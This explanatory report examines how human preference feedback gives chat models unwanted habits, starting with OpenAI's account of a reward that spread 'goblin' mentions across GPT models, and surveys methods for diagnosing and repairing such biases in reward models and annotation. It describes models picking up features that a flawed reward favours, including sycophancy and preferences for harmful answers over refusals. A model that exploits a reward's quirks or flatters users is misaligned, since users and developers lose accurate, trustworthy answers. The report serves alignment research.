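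OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of the 21 would favour the creatures only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the calculation assumes that the datasets are independent and doesn't account for OpenAI having picked this reward from several.

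Even in a matched comparison, the answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The word could then have spread because it accompanied the jokes, even if it had no effect on the score. Bhalla and colleagues, who modelled their planted-word test on the incident, describe this as a general risk of underspecified rewards. Scoring counterfactual pairs, with "goblin" swapped for an ordinary word such as "bug", could show whether the grader rewarded the word itself.

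### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions occurred without them. The company tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions tripled under the Nerdy personality, for example, they also roughly tripled without it, from a much lower starting rate.

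OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. The parallel rise fits this conclusion well, since the same model produces both sets of answers, but it would also fit a different reward that favoured creatures in every setting. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have tested the conclusion more directly, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

The company also describes how the habit could pass to later models through answers reused as training data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also showed that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become a similar habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

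GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it used the creature words even more than GPT-5.4 did. Someone who studied only GPT-5.5 would have found a diffuse habit with no link to any product setting, as one would expect if it came from annotators' shared taste. Comparing checkpoints might also have misled them, because the habit could have appeared as early as SFT. The evidence implicating the Nerdy reward came from an earlier model, whose usage data and training records OpenAI still had.

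OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the personality was retired. This drop was to be expected even without retraining, because the personality had accounted for two thirds of the mentions.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company relied on an instruction in Codex. Gizmodo reports that the instruction prohibited the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This suppresses the words without changing what the model has learned, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

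### What OpenAI left unsaid

OpenAI identified a reward that favoured the goblins, but did not explain why or say what kind of grader produced the reward. If a language model judged playfulness against a written description, it may have treated odd creatures as an easy sign of playfulness. If the grader was a reward model trained on people's choices, the annotators may have found the first few goblins charming, which would make label bias the origin after all. The reward could also reflect a response artefact, if the wittiest answers in its training data came from a model that already mentioned goblins often.

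Each explanation calls for a different repair. The developer could rewrite the description, collect new labels or vary the models that write the answers. Removing the reward, as OpenAI did, works in all three cases but doesn't show how to build the next reward.

The post also omits the size of the effect. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creature words had any advantage, so the average advantage could be large or tiny. Strong training could have turned even a tiny advantage into the habit. If OpenAI had published the advantage in points and the strength of the training, outsiders could have checked whether the reward was enough to explain the rise.

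It is also unclear when the habit began. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have started before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year by the time OpenAI published its explanation. The Nerdy reward may therefore have amplified an existing habit. OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the model first started mentioning goblins.

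## Whether diagnosis leads to better feedback

OpenAI repaired feedback it already had when it removed the reward that favoured goblins. A developer can also use a diagnosis to collect better feedback next time, by changing the annotators' instructions, the question they answer or the answers they compare. Several studies have tested repairs, and some retrained a chat model to check the result. Experiments on changing how feedback is collected are rarer and smaller. No published study appears to have started from a chat model's habit, diagnosed its cause, collected new human labels in response, and shown that a retrained model lacks the habit.

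### Adding examples that oppose a bias

After measuring how reward models differed from people, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models with extra training pairs. They searched the Skywork collection for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, and the winning answer was left as the winner. The researchers mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data close to normal conversations. They then fine-tuned the reward models on the result.

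Before this, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of test pairs. Afterwards they disagreed on 32.5%, but the average hides two failures:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

The correction went too far for structure and sycophancy. The reward models had favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones slightly less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. But the new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so training on these pairs can only lower its reward.

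Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer has a list, and that answer wins in 655 of them, which is about the rate in Skywork. If a developer adds 500 pairs in which the answer with the list always loses, its win rate falls to 44%. Each new label may be right, because the losing answer was already worse before GPT-4o added the list. But together the new labels teach a model that people dislike lists, which is false. A developer therefore has to know how much people like a feature before deciding how many such pairs to add, if any.

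The reward models' average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chat model with the corrected reward models, so it is unclear whether such a model's answers would have contained less jargon.

### Penalising length or agreement

A developer can leave the preference data alone and change the reward instead. The simplest way is to subtract a little for every token:

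new reward = reward − 0.001 × length in tokens

A 700-token answer then loses half a point more than a 200-token one. The formula penalises padding and the steps of a proof equally, so the model can lose some of its abilities.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, measured that drawback. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PPO, using this penalty, an ordinary Skywork reward model, or their own method, DIR. The table shows percentage accuracy on some of their nine tests.

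| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary reward model | Length penalty | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 72.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.9 | 84.6 | 76.0 | 84.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.1 | 68.3 | 60.4 | 70.1 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 66.5 | 53.9 | 78.9 | 62.0 |
| Average of all nine | 62.8 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 66.2 |

The penalty lowered most scores but raised the reading comprehension score, perhaps because brief answers suit that test. The effect also depended on the starting model. With another version of Llama, the penalty left the general knowledge score unchanged and slightly raised the average.

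DIR acts earlier, while the reward model is still learning. A small second network looks at the reward model's internal representation of a pair and tries to tell which answer is longer. The reward model then minimises

preference loss + λ × (estimated information about which answer is longer)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The reward model has to predict annotators' choices while revealing as little as possible about length. On a separate test of open-ended questions, the chat model trained with DIR averaged 679 tokens per answer, compared with 754 for the starting model, and a judge model preferred its answers 54.3% of the time.

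Even so, DIR removed only a small part of the link between length and reward. On a set of test answers, the correlation was 0.53 for an ordinary reward model and 0.47 with DIR. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, if the longer answers in the test were better.

The ordinary reward model's correlation of 0.53 is more surprising given its training data. In the Skywork pairs it learned from, the chosen texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707. Someone who saw the correlation but not these lengths might have blamed annotators who like long answers, and tried to collect labels in which shorter answers win more often.

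Li and colleagues also used DIR to try to reduce reward models' preference for agreement. They inserted "Yes, you are right." into many training answers, more often into chosen answers than rejected ones, and then tested the reward models on pairs in which only the worse answer had the phrase. After training on the most heavily altered dataset, an ordinary reward model picked the better answer 79.7% of the time, and one trained with DIR did so 86.2% of the time. On pairs without the phrase, the DIR model was no less accurate than the ordinary one.

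This test can't show the most likely harm from penalising agreement, because the phrase never appeared in the better answer. A reward model that gives no weight to agreement might fail to reward a truthful "yes". Real flattery is also harder to isolate than one fixed sentence, because it takes many forms.

Deleting the offending pairs has also had mixed results, though it looks safer than either kind of penalty. In the OLMo 2 experiments, deleting or swapping pairs greatly reduced compliance with harmful requests. Li and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' planted-formatting experiment and removed the pairs with a formatting bias. The reward model's preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 52.5%, but its scores on the four parts of RewardBench also fell by 4 to 8 points. The planted pairs made up only about 2% of the data and had false labels, so removing only those pairs should have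 done little harm. Some of the drop in scores may be chance variation between training runs.

### Reversing the labels

Movva and colleagues found that LMArena's voters tended to choose harmful answers over correct refusals. The researchers ranked the pairs of answers by how strongly the corresponding feature was active, reversed the labels on the top 1,000 and retrained a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

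On RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25% on safety, the reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After the reversal it scored 46.2%, and its accuracy on mathematics, instruction following and other skills stayed within the original margin of error. The new safety score is still poor, but a small set of labels had clearly caused much of the problem.

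This is the clearest case of a diagnosis leading to a successful repair. The method found an unexpected preference and identified the pairs responsible, and changing their labels had the predicted effect. As with the counterfactual pairs, the researchers checked the effect only in the reward model. They also chose the new labels themselves, without asking anyone to judge the pairs again.

They then applied the same correction to LMArena's ranking of chat models. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points in Elo, the rating system used in chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. The corrected ranking may be a better guide for a school choosing a model, but it no longer reflects what the voters chose.

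### Who decides that a preference is a flaw

LMArena asks visitors which answer they prefer, and the people who voted against refusals answered that question. Calling their votes flawed requires some standard other than the votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that the standard depends on what role the developer has given the annotators, and describes three:

- Annotators may extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to decide. The developer can then overrule any label it disagrees with.
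- They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. A label is then wrong if it misstates the facts, and a set of labels is misleading if the annotators don't resemble the community.
- They may have authority to decide on the public's behalf. The developer then has a reason to follow their choices even when it disagrees, provided that the annotators represent the public and the developer has agreed to give them this role.

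For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers screened applicants for annotation work partly for agreement with their own judgements, and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In its early work, Anthropic mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them for agreement. An unexpected taste that counts as an error in OpenAI's data could therefore be useful evidence of what annotators prefer if it appeared in Anthropic's.

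On the first account, a developer that wants its model to refuse harmful requests can simply reverse LMArena's votes. On the second, the votes are good evidence of what the site's visitors like, but not of what is safe. On the third, the voters have little standing, because they volunteered and no one selected them to represent the public. People a harmful answer might injure, such as the target of an abusive message, usually have no vote on it. So there is a good case for overruling these voters, but it depends on a judgement about harm that no analysis of the preference data can provide.

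The case for overruling people is weaker on questions of style, where no fact makes either side wrong. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators favour paragraphs, while most favour lists. A reward model trained on all the labels will learn to favour lists, and a developer that checks annotators against the majority might dismiss some of the 18% as careless. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* would let the developer settle questions of style, since developers have a legitimate interest in how their products sound.

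The developer could also account for differences between users instead of treating minority tastes as noise. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate coefficient for paragraphs to each annotator and kept the other preferences the same for everyone. With 16 conversations from an annotator, this raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by only about 1%. They restricted the adjustment to formatting because tailoring political or moral content to each user could create echo chambers.

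*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* also warns developers against claiming that the public or independent experts made decisions that the developers themselves control, because this hides who is responsible. A company would be doing this if it reversed users' votes and then said its model reflects what users want. It could avoid the problem by publishing which preferences it overruled and why.

### Changing the answers people compare

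Repairing a dataset can't recover a preference that its pairs never measured, and some researchers doubt that better collection would remove the biases the pairs do record. Termignon and colleagues, who run compar:IA, attribute many of these biases to ordinary habits of human judgement rather than annotation errors, which makes them hard to eliminate during collection. They publish the site's data so that others can correct for the biases later. But a developer controls much of what annotators see, including the answers they compare.

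Community Alignment is the best example of a habit in models leading to a new way of collecting preferences. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta-led team asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers that expressed different values, then gave the same prompts to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely within every country. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values over traditional ones and self-expression over economic and physical security, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

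Developers usually generate the candidate answers for preference data by sampling a model several times. Only 15% of the sets of four answers produced this way included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security, so annotators who would have preferred such an answer rarely had the chance to choose it. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values the answers expressed.

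To solve this, the researchers asked one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with one that emphasised security rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. The researchers then tested four ways of adapting a model to preferences, including SFT and DPO. All four taught each of the values better with these answers than with the original PRISM answers.

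They then collected 233,319 new comparisons with the method. The training tests used values chosen in advance, so they show that a model can learn from more varied answers, but not whether a model trained on the new annotators' choices would give less uniform answers.

The new process also seems to have introduced irrelevant remarks about sustainability, which annotators rejected. A developer who changes how answers are generated should therefore analyse the new pairs before paying people to label them.

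### Changing the question

The form of the question can change the preferences people express. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected two kinds of feedback on the same answers, which were written by an early chat model. Some annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7, and others chose between two answers or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the higher-scored answer was also the one people chose.

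Scores and direct choices between two answers disagreed on 58% of 500 human comparisons. This figure overstates the conflict, because it counts a pair as inconsistent when the scores were tied but people chose a winner. Annotators also disagree with each other when choosing between the same two answers. A held-out annotator matched the others' verdict only about 63% of the time.

But some of the difference was systematic. In the cases the researchers examined, people gave higher scores to answers packed with more information when rating them one at a time, but chose the more accurate answer when comparing two. A developer worried about padding might therefore do better with comparisons than with scores.

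It is hard to say whether scores or comparisons lead to a better model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on each, using feedback from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human labels for training. They then used each reward model to select the best of several answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons led the original chat model by 11.2 points, and the one trained on scores led by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the leads were 4 points for comparisons and 5 for scores. Each kind of feedback looked better when the evaluation used the same kind, so someone testing a new way of collecting feedback needs a measure that resembles neither the old way nor the new one.

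Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed only the wording of the question they asked participants. The participants compared short drives in a computer game, where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A drive that collects two coins while heading away from the destination has earned more points so far than one that collects none but heads straight for it, although the second drive shows better decisions. A learning algorithm has to assume whether people are judging the points earned or the quality of the decisions, and it learns the wrong reward if that assumption is false.

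The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's choices slightly but significantly towards paths that earned more points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards paths with better decisions, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a third wording significantly shifted choices towards a standard the researchers had not intended. Small changes in wording can therefore matter, but their effects are hard to predict without a test.

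Each wording had only nine or ten participants. The significance tests compared individual choices, many of which came from the same person, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are. The game also differs from chat, where most comparisons concern a single answer and the two standards are practically the same. The experiment gives a reason to test the wording of chat comparisons, but it doesn't show which wording would reduce padding or flattery.

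### Rating each quality separately

A single choice between two answers combines everything an annotator noticed. If annotators rate correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, the developer can decide afterwards how much each should count. In HelpSteer2, a dataset with such ratings, one well-performing combination was

overall score = 1.04 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

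The negative weight gives a wordy answer a lower score than a shorter one that is otherwise equal. A developer who finds that a model has become too wordy can make this weight more negative without collecting new labels.

The preference for long answers was part of the reason for this design. The original HelpSteer paper argued that models trained on overall preferences can learn to favour length for its own sake, and it reported a chat model trained on its separate ratings. This comes close to the full loop from diagnosis to better feedback, but it started from a known weakness of preference data in general, not from the diagnosis of a particular model.

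*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends using a different process to judge each quality. For example, experts might judge facts, a representative sample of the public might judge offensiveness, and the company's staff might set the tone. The paper cites an earlier result in which rating each quality separately worked better than giving an overall rating.

Separate ratings don't help if one quality affects how people perceive another. If a confident tone hides factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues found, annotators will score a confident but false answer too highly for correctness, and no way of weighting the ratings will remove the error.

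### Training annotators and revising guidelines

In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge drives by points earned or by quality of decisions. Ten people learned each standard, practised with feedback and then labelled 50 pairs. Both groups followed their standard significantly more closely than untrained people did. The researchers then learned a reward from each set of labels and computed the best way to play under it. Labels from people trained to judge decisions led to near-optimal play more often than labels from untrained people, but labels from people trained to count points didn't, because such labels often left the correct reward ambiguous.

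When people learned a standard in one game and applied it in another, only the simpler standard, points earned, clearly carried over. The researchers suspect that people were tired from calculating the quality of decisions and then learning a second game. Long guidelines for chat annotators might fail for a similar reason.

Min and colleagues looked for a way to give annotators feedback on real chat answers. They imagined an expert, Alice, who has time to label only 432 pairs, and a less skilled annotator, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both judge answers by a weighted sum of HelpSteer2's four ratings. Alice uses the weights in the formula above, and Bob uses different ones.

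Suppose answer A scores 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 1 for verbosity, while answer B scores 3, 4, 3 and 4. Alice's totals are 6.6 for A and 5.1 for B, so she chooses A. If Bob gives verbosity a weight of 1 and everything else 0.5, his totals are 6 and 9, and he chooses B.

The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and used influence functions to find which labels made the model worse at predicting Alice's choices. They then used a simple classifier to compare the ratings of the helpful and harmful pairs, and adjusted Bob's weights based on the difference. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough to raise Bob's agreement with her by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

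Bob is a program that can adjust four numerical weights on command, which a person can't do. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators would probably learn from a few striking examples instead of thousands of scores. Real experts and novices might also disagree about how correct an answer is, whereas Alice and Bob always share the same ratings. The experiment shows that influence scores contain useful information for a coach, but nobody has yet used them to coach a person.

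There is even less evidence about written guidelines, although they are probably what developers change most often. A good test would have people label the same pairs under old and new instructions, but the well-known open datasets don't allow that comparison. PRISM and Community Alignment, for example, share an instruction but have different answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* lists how instructions affect annotators as a question that still needs experiments.

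Telling annotators why the guidelines have changed could have side effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people overrode their own judgement when they knew their answers would train an AI system. Annotators who learn that the last model flattered users might start rejecting answers that agree with a user who is right.

### How close these studies come to the full loop

| Change in collection | Did a trained model's habit prompt it? | Who supplied the new labels? | What did researchers train? |
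|---|---|---|---|
| More varied answers | Yes, uniform values in 21 models | People in five countries | Chat models, but in earlier tests with values chosen in advance |
| Scores or comparisons | No | People and GPT-3.5 | Reward models, on GPT-3.5's labels only |
| Reworded question | No | 9 or 10 people per wording | Rewards for a simple game |
| Trained annotators | No | 10 people per standard | Rewards for a simple game |
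| Separate ratings | Partly, a known bias towards length | People | A chat model |
| Guidance from influence scores | No | A simulated annotator | A reward model |

Companies may have done more in private. After the GPT-4o episode, for example, OpenAI promised to change how it collects feedback, but it has not published a comparison of models trained before and after the change.

An experiment that closed the loop would also be a strong test of the diagnosis. Suppose a chat model often states falsehoods confidently, either because its annotators like that tone (which clearer guidelines might correct) or because they miss the errors (which would take fact-checking tools). The experiment could run as follows:

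1. Annotators compare answers from an open SFT model under ordinary guidelines. The researchers train the model on these labels with DPO and measure how often it makes confident errors.
2. The annotators judge counterfactual pairs that make the same false claim in a confident and a cautious tone. Half of them know that the claim is false. If only the others prefer the confident version, the problem is probably unnoticed errors.
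3. The researchers publish their diagnosis, then randomly assign new annotators to label the original pairs in one of three ways: with the old guidelines, with guidelines that warn against a confident tone, or with the old guidelines and a fact-checking tool.
4. They train several models on each set of labels, starting from the same SFT model and using the same settings. They count confident errors on new questions, and also needless hedging, in case the correction overshoots.

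The diagnosis passes if the remedy based on it works better than the other one. Repeating the old process matters because new annotators might differ from the original ones even with the same instructions. Training a further model on the original labels after a repair such as relabelling would show whether collecting new labels was worth the money. If the annotators had written the prompts themselves, the researchers could also vary whether people judge answers to their own prompts, to test the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues.

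The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose confident answers win 55% of mixed pairs under the old guidelines and 50% under a successful remedy. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 1,600 independent judgements per group, and more if each person judges many pairs. Training would need more labels. If each of the three groups used 10,000 comparisons, at one to ten dollars each, the labels would cost $30,000 to $300,000.

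A company that already employs annotators could learn much of this for less by keeping a randomly chosen tenth of them on the old guidelines for a few weeks after a revision. Both groups would label some of the same pairs, and the company would train a small model on each group's labels.
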